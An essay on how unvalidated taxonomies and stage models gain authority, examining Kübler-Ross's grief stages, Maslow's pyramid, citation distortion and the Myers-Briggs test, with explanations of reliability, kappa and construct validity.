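# How untested classifications gain authority in young fields, and what this means for AI risk frameworks

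## What a classification claims, and what would show that it holds

A taxonomy is a set of named categories that people use to sort things. A level scheme is a taxonomy whose categories are ranked. A stage model is a level scheme that also claims things pass through the levels in a fixed order. Psychologists, doctors, managers and, more recently, AI companies and regulators rely on all three, and quite a few of these schemes became standard before anyone had shown that they sort cases correctly or predict anything. Validating a scheme means testing whether its specific claims hold for the way people use it. An unvalidated scheme may still be right.

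The five stages of grief are a familiar case. The psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance in *On Death and Dying* (1969), on the strength of her interviews with terminally ill patients. The stages then became a popular account of something else, how people mourn a death. Avis, Stroebe and Schut (2021), in *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet*, went through 72 websites with information about grief and found the five stages on 44 of them. Half of those 44 presented the stages as fact. Four mentioned the lack of research. (Many more, 26, did warn that the stages needn't come in order, which is an odd thing to have to add to a list of stages. Kübler-Ross herself later wrote much the same.)

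Nearly forty years after the book, *An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief* (Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) tested the theory on 233 bereaved people in Connecticut. It measured disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance between 1 and 24 months after the death. Acceptance was the most common response throughout, and yearning was the dominant painful one. Disbelief didn't dominate at the start, although stage theory predicts that it would. But when the researchers rescaled the measures, the responses peaked in the predicted order: disbelief at one month, yearning at four, anger at five and depression at six, with acceptance rising to the end.

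The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute announced, in *Study confirms normal patterns of grief, highlights yearning*, that the data had "confirmed" the stage theory, while the medical trade publication Patient Care reported that the same study had "debunked" it. The data contradicted the theory's claim about which feeling dominates when, but matched its claim about the order in which the feelings peak. Neither result settles whether individual mourners go through the sequence, since averages over 233 people can peak in that order even if few of them went through it. *An examination of stage theory of grief* (Holland and Neimeyer, 2010) found limited support for the stages in a sample of 614 bereaved young adults. How far a person had made sense of the loss predicted grief much better than the time since it happened.

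### Six claims a scheme can make

Arguments like the one over grief are hard to follow until someone says which claim is in dispute. A classification can make at least six kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The names are useful | People communicate or find information better with the names than without them |
| People sort cases alike | Independent raters sort the same cases and agree more often than chance would produce |
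| The groups are really distinct | Few cases fall between the groups, in a sample that includes the unclear cases |
| The levels are ordered | An independent measure of the ranked quality rises from level to level; for a stage model, the same cases, observed repeatedly, move through the levels in order |
| Membership predicts outcomes | Researchers classify first and record outcomes later, and the classes forecast those outcomes |
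| Using the scheme improves decisions | Decisions made with the scheme turn out better than comparable decisions made without it |

Success on one row of the table mostly doesn't count towards success on the next. For example, people can find a name useful without sorting cases by it consistently. Two psychologists may both find "aggressiveness" a handy word while one means only open assault and the other includes repressed hostility. Kendell and Jablensky (2003) recall in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* that until the 1970s psychiatrists in different countries, and even in different centres within one country, used "schizophrenia" in different ways.

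Psychiatry later fixed much of that problem with explicit diagnostic rules, and agreement rose dramatically, at least in research settings. This didn't settle whether the disorders were separate things, because a clear rule produces agreement wherever someone draws the line. Two people with a tape measure will agree on who is taller than 180 centimetres, but that doesn't mean there are two kinds of people. Kendell and Jablensky proposed that a category defined by its symptoms should count as distinct only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from its neighbours, meaning that intermediate cases exist but are uncommon. They thought most psychiatric diagnoses hadn't passed this test, mainly because hardly anyone had run the right studies.

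Those studies can easily find separate groups where none exist. If researchers recruit patients from a clinic and healthy volunteers from somewhere else, the pooled sample will lack the people in between. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, simulated this with a trait that varied smoothly, and the pooled data consistently looked like two separate groups. Cluster analysis, which uses software to sort cases by similarity, doesn't solve the problem, because it imposes groups on the data without testing whether they exist. In the 14 studies of developmental conditions that Toffalini and colleagues reviewed, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and language impairment looked continuous. The evidence for a distinct category was stronger for autism, but many of the studies behind it had pooled their samples in this way.

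Whether categories are distinct is independent of whether they have an order. Different microbes cause different infectious fevers, and doctors can tell the microbes apart, but nobody uses those differences to rank the fevers from lowest to highest. Blood pressure does have a real order, but it varies continuously with no gap anywhere in the range, so doctors choose the cutoff for "hypertension" on practical grounds.

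A classification can have either property and still not predict outcomes. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* (Rodríguez Puente, 2026) notes that evidence that a psychiatric category is a real, bounded group shows little about whether the diagnosis is stable over time or helps in the clinic.

The last gap, between forecasting and deciding, gets the least attention. A scheme can forecast well and still change nothing, for instance because every group receives the same treatment or because the people in charge already knew what it would show. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, a review of psychiatric classification, lists three places to look for a scheme's practical worth: whether people use it, how it affects their decisions, and what happens to the patients. In the grief study, Maciejewski and colleagues suggested that mourners who still score high on the painful indicators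 after six months might benefit from further evaluation. That suggestion is sensible, but to support it, someone would have to compare mourners who got the evaluation with similar mourners who didn't. The study measured when feelings peak, which doesn't show whether evaluation helps.

### Names, ranks and distances

Part of what a scheme claims depends on what its labels mean as numbers. The usual vocabulary goes back to the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens, who set it out in *Science* in 1946, according to Queensborough Community College's *Levels of Measurement*. On a nominal scale the labels only tell things apart, like the numbers on football shirts; the sixteen types of the Myers-Briggs personality test are nominal. An ordinal scale adds rank. The hardness of minerals is the stock example, and the AI Safety Levels of the company Anthropic, which name tiers of safeguards, are ordinal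 too. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the distances also mean something: from 10 to 20 degrees is as far as from 20 to 30. (Stevens's fourth type, the ratio scale, has a true zero as well, so that "twice as much" makes sense.)

In Stevens's scheme, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, the median is a proper summary of ordinal data, but the mean requires an interval scale. Suppose one company has three products at levels 1, 1 and 4 of some danger scale, and another has three products at level 2. Both average 2. Renaming the top level "10" keeps the levels in the same order but doubles the first company's average to 4, while the second company's stays at 2. The medians, 1 and 2, don't change. So anyone who averages levels, or treats the step from 2 to 3 as the same size as the step from 3 to 4, is assuming something about distances that the ranking does not support.

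Not all statisticians accept these rules. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that people who build Stevens's types into statistical software ignore both the original criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. Their dispute is about which calculations to forbid, and it does not justify assuming equal distances between levels without evidence.

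### Measuring whether people sort alike

Reliability is how far repeated or independent applications of a scheme give the same result. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, and it can be badly misleading when one category is rare. Suppose two raters each sort the same 100 cases as low or high:

| | Rater B: low | Rater B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: low | 70 | 10 | 80 |
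| Rater A: high | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 cases out of 100, which sounds respectable. But each rater calls 80% of cases low, so they would agree a good deal even if neither looked at the cases. If both handed out labels at random in these proportions, they would both say "low" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say "high" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 68%. Kappa, the standard correction, subtracts it:

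kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find it more intuitive to count disagreements. In this example, chance alone would produce 32 disagreements and the raters had 20, which is 37.5% fewer.

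Agreement is even worse for the rare category. Each rater called 20 cases high, but they agreed on only 10 of them, so agreement on "high" is 50%, against 87.5% on "low". Of the 30 cases that at least one rater called high, both raters called only a third high. If a "high" label triggers an operation or an expensive safeguard, these figures, which can't be seen in the overall 80%, are the ones that matter.

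Kappa varies with how common each category is. If agreement stays at 80% but the categories are equally common (40 cases low for both, 40 high for both, 10 each way), chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.6. Kappa also varies with the definition of chance. If chance means tossing a fair coin, as some researchers calculate it, the original table also gives 0.6. The usual verbal grades, under which 0.375 counts as "fair", come from the statisticians Landis and Koch. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which applies these grades to surgeons' readings of broken shoulders, acknowledges that they are arbitrary. It is best to publish the whole table so that readers can calculate any of these numbers.

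Low reliability weakens every later claim on the list. If two raters put the same case in different groups, at most one is right, and their disagreement adds error to any forecast based on the groups. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* describes reliability as an upper limit on a scheme's validity. High reliability raises that limit but doesn't make the scheme valid, just as a bathroom scale can give consistent readings that are all five kilos too high.

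### Construct and predictive validity

Predictive validity is the more straightforward kind of evidence. Researchers apply the test or scheme, wait, record an outcome that matters, and compute how well the results predicted it. An employer who gives applicants a wooden-block puzzle doesn't need to care about skill with blocks, or have a theory of what the puzzle measures, as long as the scores predict good work.

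This requires an outcome that everyone accepts as the right one, and often there isn't one. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses that situation. A construct is an attribute that people infer and cannot observe directly, such as anxiety, and construct validity is evidence that a measure captures the attribute it is named after. In the paper's main example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they've failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures anxiety. It might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students may also sweat over exams. The two readings lead to different predictions. Ambition should go with career aims, and it shouldn't make anyone sweat over a threat to their money. If the scores also track friends'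 ratings of tenseness and are unrelated to career aims, the results support the anxiety reading over the ambition reading.

The name of a scheme is justified only as far as evidence supports the predicted connections around its construct, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. They also wanted to estimate the degree of validity rather than give a verdict, and showed how one might set bounds on it. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, then tentatively at least 0.60² = 36% of that variation does reflect creativity. This puts the share between 36% and 84%, a wide range that further evidence could narrow.

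Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, widened the idea in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the action someone takes on it, not to the test itself. A test can be valid for one use but not another, so each new use needs fresh evidence that the test is relevant and useful there. The American testing profession's *Standards* open with a similar definition, which *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) quotes before asking whether the profession agrees on what it means. Messick used "score" to mean any summary of consistent observations, whether of people, institutions or objects, so his argument applies to a danger level as much as an exam mark. He also named two standard ways a measure can fail. It can be too narrow and miss part of what its name implies, or it can pick up something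 extraneous, as a history exam does when it partly tests reading.

For Kendell and Jablensky, by contrast, a diagnostic category is either valid or not, whatever the context, and questions of degree and purpose belong under "utility". Someone who reads both literatures will therefore find the same scheme called valid in one and invalid in the other, on the same evidence. It's safer to avoid "valid" where possible and say specifically that a scheme identifies distinct groups, forecasts well, or leads to better decisions.

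### Young fields, and using a scheme before anyone has tested it

A field counts as young here, largely regardless of its age in years, when it has few agreed measures, few recorded outcomes, and people who urgently want guidance from it. Without agreed measures, construct validation stalls, because researchers who mean different things by a term can't be convinced by the same result. Without recorded outcomes, they have nothing to forecast. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a new construct has few known connections to anything else, and that many psychologists who lacked good criteria had either left their tests unvalidated or offered plausible reasoning as validation. This becomes a practical problem when the demand for guidance is urgent, because doctors, managers and officials have to act on something in the meantime, and they will use the scheme that already exists.

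A shared vocabulary is useful even if its boundaries are arbitrary, because people can't pool their observations without one. Kendell and Jablensky deny that most psychiatric diagnoses are valid in their sense of the word, but they call many of them invaluable because a diagnosis lets clinicians draw on a large stock of information about how similar patients fared. Messick accepted that some evidence may be impossible to get, and in that case asked for a compelling argument that the remaining evidence is enough for the intended use. The argument presumably has to be stronger when the stakes are higher, so labels that decide who gets treatment need far more support than labels for sorting a reading list.

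Once a category is in general use, people start to assume that it's a real thing in the world, and that it explains the cases it was only meant to describe. Kendell and Jablensky call this problem reification. An official list with precise definitions encourages it, even when the list's preface warns against it.

The most hopeful precedent is the thermometer. People began with a vague notion of hot and cold and a poor instrument for measuring it, the hand. The height of a column of mercury roughly tracked what they felt, different observers read it alike, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists only later developed a theory of heat that explained why, and by then people had long trusted the thermometer over the hand. Cronbach and Meehl describe this as a legitimate way of lifting oneself by one's bootstraps. It worked because people kept taking readings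 that could have come out wrong. If the melting points had varied widely, somebody would have noticed. When a scheme's users keep no such records, it can stay in use for decades without anyone having the chance to notice that it fails.

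## How Maslow's theory of needs became a pyramid

The American psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed that people have five sets of basic needs, and that the more basic ones usually take priority. Textbooks print his theory as a pyramid, with bodily needs such as food at the bottom, followed by safety, love, esteem and, at the top, self-actualization, the fulfilment of a person's own potential. Maslow seems never to have drawn one. He expected other people to test the theory. *A Theory of Human Motivation* (Maslow, 1943) presented it as a suggested framework for research, which "must stand or fall" by studies that nobody had yet done. By the time reviewers had collected such studies and found little support for the theory, managers and their teachers had been using a simpler version for years.

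### What Maslow claimed in 1943

Maslow called the relation between the needs "prepotency". Someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will most probably want food most, and a starving person may think about nothing else. Once there is enough to eat, the need for safety becomes dominant, then love, esteem and finally self-actualization. He based this mainly on clinical experience. He had very little evidence about self-actualization because, by his own account, people whose other four needs were satisfied were the exception in his society.

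He then took a good deal of it back. The order was "not nearly as rigid" as he had made it sound, and he listed seven kinds of exception. Some people seem to care more about esteem than about love. Some innately creative people go on creating although their basic needs are unsatisfied. A person who has been out of work for long enough may be content for life with having enough to eat, and martyrs give up everything for an ideal. (Maslow explained some of these away. People who put esteem first, he thought, usually wanted it as a means of getting love.)

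Maslow thought a need could appear before the previous one was completely satisfied. In his view, most normal people were partly satisfied and partly unsatisfied in all five needs at once. He made up figures to illustrate this: the average citizen might be 85% satisfied in bodily needs, 70% in safety, 50% in love, 40% in self-esteem and 10% in self-actualization. Each need would emerge gradually. If a need was only 10% satisfied, the next might not appear at all, but at 25% the next might have emerged by 5%. He also wrote that most behaviour serves several needs at once, and that he did not claim his classification applied to all cultures.

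With these qualifications, the theory describes a usual order of priority. It is looser than a stage model, because a person can be on all five levels at once and can return to a lower level when a need there goes unmet again. A five-layer pyramid suggests a much stricter order.

### From a talk for managers to a consultant's diagram

*Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?* (Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard, 2019) traces how Maslow's theory became a pyramid, using published books, letters and the Maslow archive in Ohio. The theory reached managers mainly through Douglas McGregor, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1956 he presented the hierarchy of needs to senior executives, and wrote to Maslow that it had "fired their imagination". The next year he used it in an address at MIT, where he credited Maslow and warned that he would be overgeneralising and would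 "ignore important qualifications".

*Management Review* then printed an article based on the address, which went to all 30,000 members of the American Management Association. The article omitted both the credit and the warning, and nobody has established why. McGregor's book *The Human Side of Enterprise* (1960) set out the hierarchy again and named Maslow only in a chapter's reference list. In a 1974 survey, members of the Academy of Management chose the book as the most seminal contribution to their literature. Many readers apparently thought the hierarchy was part of Theory Y.

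In 1957 McGregor wrote to Maslow asking whether there was any further research behind self-actualization. Maslow replied that McGregor had done "a very fine job" with the address and promised to send his recent papers. But Maslow had done no further research on the theory. He had lost interest in empirical work and was content to leave it to others.

Other writers turned the theory into pictures. Keith Davis's textbook *Human Relations in Business* (1957) showed the needs as a flight of steps, numbered first to fifth in "order of priority", with an executive in a suit raising a flag at the top. Three years later Charles McDermid, a consulting psychologist, published what seems to be the first pyramid, in an article called "How Money Motivates Men". He advised managers to use it to assess their employees' needs and adjust pay packages to match, aiming for "maximum motivation at lowest cost".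 Bridgman and colleagues infer that McDermid had seen Davis's steps, because both men called the top level "self-realization", which was neither Maslow's term nor McGregor's.

Labels turn out to be good evidence of who copied whom:

| Version | Third level | Fourth level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maslow, 1943 | love | esteem | self-actualization |
| McGregor, 1957 and 1960 | social | ego | self-fulfilment |
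| Davis, 1957 | attention; social activity | esteem; self-respect | self-realization |
| McDermid, 1960 | social | esteem | self-realization |
| Textbook by Robbins and colleagues, 2015 | social | esteem | self-actualization |

The 2015 textbook gives a 1987 edition of Maslow's own book as its source, but the label in that book is "belongingness and love". Another textbook, by Bateman and Snell, cites the 1943 paper for "social" and "ego" needs, and Maslow used neither label there. Presumably these authors took the labels from later versions of the theory and cited the original. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* has a name for this practice: "invisible triangular citation", in which an author learns about a work through an intermediary and cites only the work itself. (Bridgman and colleagues suggest that McGregor invented the two labels. That is less certain,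 since they also mention a 1937 theory by Langer with physical, social and egoistic needs. Either way, the labels didn't come from Maslow.)

Almost everyone involved had a reason to like the simple version. Consultants could sell it. Management teachers, who wanted more standing in the universities, gained a founding father from an established discipline. Writers of the major management textbooks of the late 1970s and 1980s needed material that looked practical, fitted in a figure and was easy to test. Maslow benefited too. He lived for ten years after McDermid's article, and Bridgman and colleagues found no sign that he objected to the pyramid. His diaries from those years describe money troubles, poor health and a feeling that psychologists undervalued him, while the business world was offering him fees and admiration.

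The interviewer in Scientific American's *Who Created Maslow's Iconic Pyramid?* mentions a former student who recalled Maslow showing a slide of the pyramid in class at Brooklyn College. Maslow had moved to Brandeis University by 1957, so if the memory is accurate, the pyramid is probably older than both Davis's steps and McDermid's article. But this is a single second-hand recollection, and an extensive search of Maslow's papers found nothing to support it.

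The simplified wording, more than the pyramid, probably made Maslow's theory popular, and the pyramid then helped to keep it popular. Bridgman and colleagues think the pyramid helped the theory a lot, though they admit the link is hard to prove. But their search of Google's scanned books found that "Maslow's ladder" was a common phrase until the 1980s, when "Maslow's pyramid" became dominant. By then McGregor's book had been famous for two decades.

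The pyramid was simple, but it also had a respected psychologist's name on it and a shape that people could grasp at a glance. Simplicity alone was not enough, since hardly anyone remembers the SOAR scheme (security, opportunity, acceptance and recognition) that Robert Burns offered managers in 1959. People could teach the pyramid without having read Maslow and learn it without asking what the evidence was. The drawing left out Maslow's exceptions, which made his theory look more certain.

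### What the tests found

Researchers began testing the hierarchy in the 1960s. When the results were disappointing, they tended to blame the studies and keep the theory. In 1976 Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the results in *Maslow Reconsidered*.

Ten of the reviewed studies used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which questionnaire answers rise and fall together. If the five needs are distinct, people's answers about safety should be more closely related to each other than to their answers about esteem, and likewise for the other needs. The ten studies didn't consistently find the five groups. They found some evidence for two broader ones, roughly needs that come from lacking something and needs for growth. In three other studies, people ranked the needs, and their rankings only partly matched Maslow's order.

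A better way to test the order is to follow the same people over time, since satisfying one need should make the next one more important. In 1972, Edward Lawler and Lloyd Suttle reported little support for the theory after following 187 managers in two organisations. Wahba and Bridwell found no support in the longitudinal studies as a group. They also complained that Maslow's loose language made his "almost a nontestable theory". Studies of people at work provide little evidence about Maslow's most plausible claim, that extreme hunger crowds out everything else, because salaried managers rarely experience such hunger.

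The largest test came much later and addressed a different question, how the fulfillment of needs relates to well-being. In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), Louis Tay and Ed Diener analyzed Gallup World Poll answers from about 60,000 people in 123 countries, collected between 2005 and 2010. The needs covered were food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and control over one's own life. They compared these answers with how people rated their lives and what feelings they reported. In every region, people who had more of these needs fulfilled reported greater well-being. Basic needs mattered most for how people rated their lives, while social support and respect mattered most for positive feelings.

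The order mattered much less. Fulfilling a given need went with greater well-being largely regardless of whether the others were fulfilled. In a University of Illinois press release, Diener called Maslow's theory "largely correct" but noted an important departure from it: people can report good relationships and self-actualization even when their basic needs and safety are not completely fulfilled.

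"Largely correct" is generous. The survey is strong evidence that the things on Maslow's list matter to people almost everywhere, which nobody had shown on this scale. But most rival lists of human needs contain much the same items, so the result doesn't support his list over the others. His theory was also about what people will be motivated to pursue next, which a survey of well-being at one moment can't test. The studies that did test it found no fixed sequence. The needs have held up as ingredients of a good life, but the strict order and the division into exactly five kinds have not.

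### Did the critics test the wrong theory?

Bridgman and colleagues argue that most of the familiar criticisms apply to McGregor's version of the theory, not to Maslow's. The 1943 paper supports them on several points. Maslow denied that people pursue one need at a time, that a need must be completely satisfied before the next appears, and that everyone follows the same order. Even what Diener announced as a departure from Maslow hardly departs from the paper, which describes an imaginary citizen whose need for love is half satisfied while bodily needs are only 85% satisfied and safety needs 70%.

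In defending Maslow, Bridgman and colleagues wrongly attribute to McGregor, rather than to Maslow, the view that a satisfied need stops motivating people. Maslow had already written that "a satisfied need is not a motivator" and that one must consider it "for all practical purposes simply not to exist". He added that the point deserved emphasis because every other theory he knew had overlooked or contradicted it. McGregor came close to paraphrasing him when he wrote of satisfied needs that "for practical purposes they exist no longer". The longitudinal studies tested very nearly this claim, so on this point the critics were addressing Maslow's own theory.

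(Misquotation is easy even for people who are on the lookout for it. Bridgman and colleagues quote Maslow as saying that he did not claim self-actualization was universal, with that word supplied in brackets. In the original, the sentence is about his whole classification of needs, which would have helped their case more.)

The qualifications also make it hard to think of a result that would count against the theory. Maslow allowed that the order can reverse, that all five needs can be active together, and that people may not act on the need they feel most strongly. To test the 1943 version fairly, researchers would have to decide in advance how many exceptions to allow. They might predict, for example, that in at least 70% of people a rise in safety comes before a rise in the desire for love. Maslow never committed to a number like that, and his percentages were only illustrations.

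The defence supports Maslow's reputation as a careful writer more than it supports his theory. The evidence counts heavily against the strict version, which matters because managers learned that version. The milder version remains mostly untested and would give a manager little guidance about any particular employee.

### How citation turns a conjecture into a fact

In the pyramid's history, qualifications disappeared from a few influential documents. The neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a similar process through an entire research literature in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). Many papers on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, said that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the muscle. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed this claim and mapped the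 675 citations between them.

Ten of these papers were the main sources of original data on whether the protein and related molecules were abnormally present in patients' muscle. Four supported the claim, all from the same laboratory. The other six, including two from that laboratory, weakened or contradicted it. Later papers cited the ten 214 times, and 94% of those citations went to the supportive four. On average, each supportive paper received about 50 citations and each critical one about two.

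Review articles then multiplied the effect. If one review cites four data papers and 50 later papers cite the review, there are only 54 citations, but they form 50 × 4 = 200 chains from a later paper through the review to the data. None of the 50 later authors needs to have looked at the data. In Greenberg's network, 95% of all such chains ran through four reviews by one research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while supportive chains grew 777-fold to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 chains.

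Some statements became more certain as later papers cited them. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it to support the unqualified statement that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting such claims about timing, and nine of them were to papers that contained nothing on the subject. He found similar distortions in eight of the nine funded grant proposals he obtained from the US National Institutes of Health, and some applicants used them to justify their funding requests.

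To see how much the neglect of critical papers mattered, Greenberg simulated a version of the map in which every supportive statement also acknowledged comparable critical work available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then scored as authorities, on a measure like those search engines use to rank web pages.

Greenberg studied only one claim, and he did not test whether that claim, about beta amyloid, was true. His figures show that citation can create authority, but not how often it does. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* describes citation inaccuracies and distortions as common in biomedicine. Still, nobody can check every source, and Greenberg accepts that many claims researchers repeat on trust rest on sound data.

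The hierarchy of needs also went from conjecture to accepted fact. Management textbooks often print the objections to Maslow right beside the pyramid, whereas researchers on the muscle disease mostly ignored the unwelcome data. The objections are useful for teaching because a textbook writer can begin a chapter with Maslow, call him simplistic and move on to later theories. Psychology students may hear less about the evidence, since Diener complained in another University of Illinois release that courses rarely mention any research behind the theory. Robbins and Judge explain that "old theories, especially intuitive ones, die hard", and they keep the hierarchy in their own textbook even though they criticise it.

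## How the Myers-Briggs test spread, and what it measures

Maslow's hierarchy had no owner, so it spread through the consultants and textbook writers who found it useful. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire that sorts people into sixteen personality types, does have owners. Over the past fifty years it has acquired a publisher, a training business, a research centre and a journal, as well as a very large number of people who took the test and liked what they read about themselves. Nearly all of these people and organisations have a reason to keep the test in use, whether or not the types exist.

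The standard version has 93 either/or questions. The answers put a person on one side or the other of four scales:

| Scale | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Where energy goes | Extraversion (E): other people and events | Introversion (I): inner thoughts and experiences |
| How people take in information | Sensing (S): the five senses | Intuition (N): hunches and impressions |
| How people decide | Thinking (T): mainly logic | Feeling (F): mainly personal values |
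| How people like to live | Judging (J): structure and plans | Perceiving (P): open options |

A person's type is one letter from each row, such as ESTJ or INFP.

### From Jung to a publisher

Katharine Briggs, an American housewife with a degree in agriculture, had worked out her own classification of personalities before she read *Psychological Types* by the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung, which came out in English in 1923. According to The Myers-Briggs Company, she then dropped her scheme and adopted his. Three of the test's four scales come from Jung's book. Briggs and her daughter, Isabel Briggs Myers, made the fourth (judging or perceiving) explicit. Neither woman had any training in psychology or testing. This is a weak argument against the test, though critics like to mention it, because a questionnaire can be good whoever wrote it, and professionals have since revised this one several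 times.

Myers produced the first version in 1943. According to the company's timeline, she spent the next decade trying out new forms of the test on more than 5,000 medical students and 10,000 nurses. In 1957 she reached an agreement with the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the SAT, the American college admission test. *What Personality Tests Really Deliver* (Menand, 2018) reports that the director of ETS, Henry Chauncey, wanted to move beyond tests of mental ability.

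ETS had its own researchers evaluate the test. *A Description and Evaluation of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* (Ross and Stricker, 1962) covers the theory, the construction of the test and its results in 184 pages, with data on nine groups that ranged from high school students to divinity students and new recruits at Westinghouse. A companion paper, *An Assessment of Some Structural Properties of the Jungian Personality Typology* (Stricker and Ross, 1962), addressed the more basic question of whether people really come in two kinds on each scale. It looked for several consequences that would follow if they did.

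If people fall into distinct types, scores should form two humps, with few people in between. Other measures related to the trait should change abruptly at the dividing line. For example, the number of evenings people spend out should jump, or start rising at a different rate, where introverts end and extraverts begin. The four letters together should also carry more information than they do separately, or else "INTJ" is only shorthand for four separate facts. Jung's theory implied that people without a clear type would cope worse with life.

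Stricker and Ross found little evidence for any of this. The score distributions had no clear second peak, and with one exception, nothing changed at the dividing line between types. The scales didn't interact, and people with unclear types were no worse adjusted than anyone else. Stricker and Ross suggested that either Jung's theory doesn't fit reality or the test doesn't capture the theory, and left the question to further research.

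ETS published the test in 1962, primarily for research. According to Menand, it was almost forgotten by the time Briggs died in 1968. That year Mary McCaulley, a psychology professor at the University of Florida, came across it, and she and Myers turned it into a professional operation. In 1975 Consulting Psychologists Press, now The Myers-Briggs Company, published the test for practical use.

Menand thinks the timing explains the test's success. Employers in the 1950s wanted to identify good managers, and a questionnaire about people's taste in books didn't seem suited to that. After 1970, more Americans were losing jobs or changing careers, and there was a market for a friendly way to take stock of oneself. This is plausible, though hard to prove. It would also explain how the test could succeed a few years later with experts still unconvinced, since the new customers wanted something else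 from it.

### Publisher, certificates and journal

The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the test, reports in *History Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs® Assessment* that as many as 1.5 million people take it each year. The company's earlier white paper, *Creating Clarity*, reports that the test was used in 115 countries and, within the previous five years, by 88 of the Fortune 100 companies, though a company presumably counts even if only one department ran one workshop. Menand puts the number of test-takers at more than two million a year. The two billion dollars often cited in articles about the test is Merve Emre's estimate, in *The Personality Brokers*, for the whole personality-testing industry, which has more than two thousand products.

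The company also sells courses that certify people to give the test. The AAMC, the association of American medical schools, tells its members that only someone certified by the company or by the Center for Applications of Psychological Type should administer and interpret it. The rule makes sense, because an untrained adviser could easily tell a student that her type isn't suited to surgery, and the AAMC specifically discourages using the results to point students towards one specialty. But the rule also means that the people who know the test best have invested in it and earn part of their living from it, which gives them a reason not to question the types.

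This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Practitioners regularly see a roomful of people nod as they read their profiles, and that vivid reaction feels like evidence. They rarely see the same people retake the test two months later.

The Myers & Briggs Foundation, which looks after Myers's legacy, had an in-house journal, the *Journal of Psychological Type*, from 1975 to 2015 and has since published a yearly digest of other people's studies. The Center keeps a database of more than 10,000 articles, books and chapters on type. Some readers have taken this volume of research as overwhelming support for the test. The US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, tells its staff on the page *Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* that "thousands of research studies" back the test and that it is reliable and valid.

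Most of these studies, however, didn't evaluate the test itself. *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* (Erford, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 193 studies from 1999 to 2024 that used the standard form, with 57,170 participants. Of these, 178 reported how many people had each type, ten reported whether people answered the questions on each scale consistently, and six compared the scales with other personality tests. Outside the publisher's manual, the review found no study that examined the test's structure or gave the test to the same people twice. The Foundation replies that the review missed several retest studies published in the early 2000s. In a systematic review of the test's validity and reliability, Randall and colleagues found that seven of 221 potential studies met their criteria.

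Researchers who study which types are common among nurses assume that the types are real, so a thousand such studies would enlarge the database without adding evidence for that assumption.

Ownership has had advantages too. The publisher has paid for new scoring methods and a nationally representative sample of 3,009 people, and the Foundation's digest reported the gaps that Erford and colleagues found. Nobody has that responsibility for Maslow's pyramid. An owner can pay to improve a scheme but is badly placed to conclude that its central idea is wrong, and in this case the central idea, the sixteen types, is also the product.

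### Why people recognise themselves

The best-known experiment on why people believe personality descriptions is a classroom trick from 1948 or so. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, describes how 39 students in his introductory psychology class filled in a questionnaire about hobbies, reading, ambitions and the like. A week later each of them received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. All 39 sketches were identical. They consisted of 13 statements that Forer had taken largely from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." (It was a quiz day, so he could seat the students two places apart without making them suspicious.)

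Before he told them, the students rated both the sketch and the questionnaire from 0 to 5:

| Rating | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the sketch revealed their personality | 0 | 1 | 4 | 18 | 16 | 4.26 |
| How well the questionnaire revealed personality | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 13 | 4.31 |

On average they accepted about ten of the 13 statements as true of themselves. Thirty-four of the 39 agreed that they were sometimes extroverted and sociable and at other times introverted and reserved, a statement that covers both ends of the first Myers-Briggs scale.

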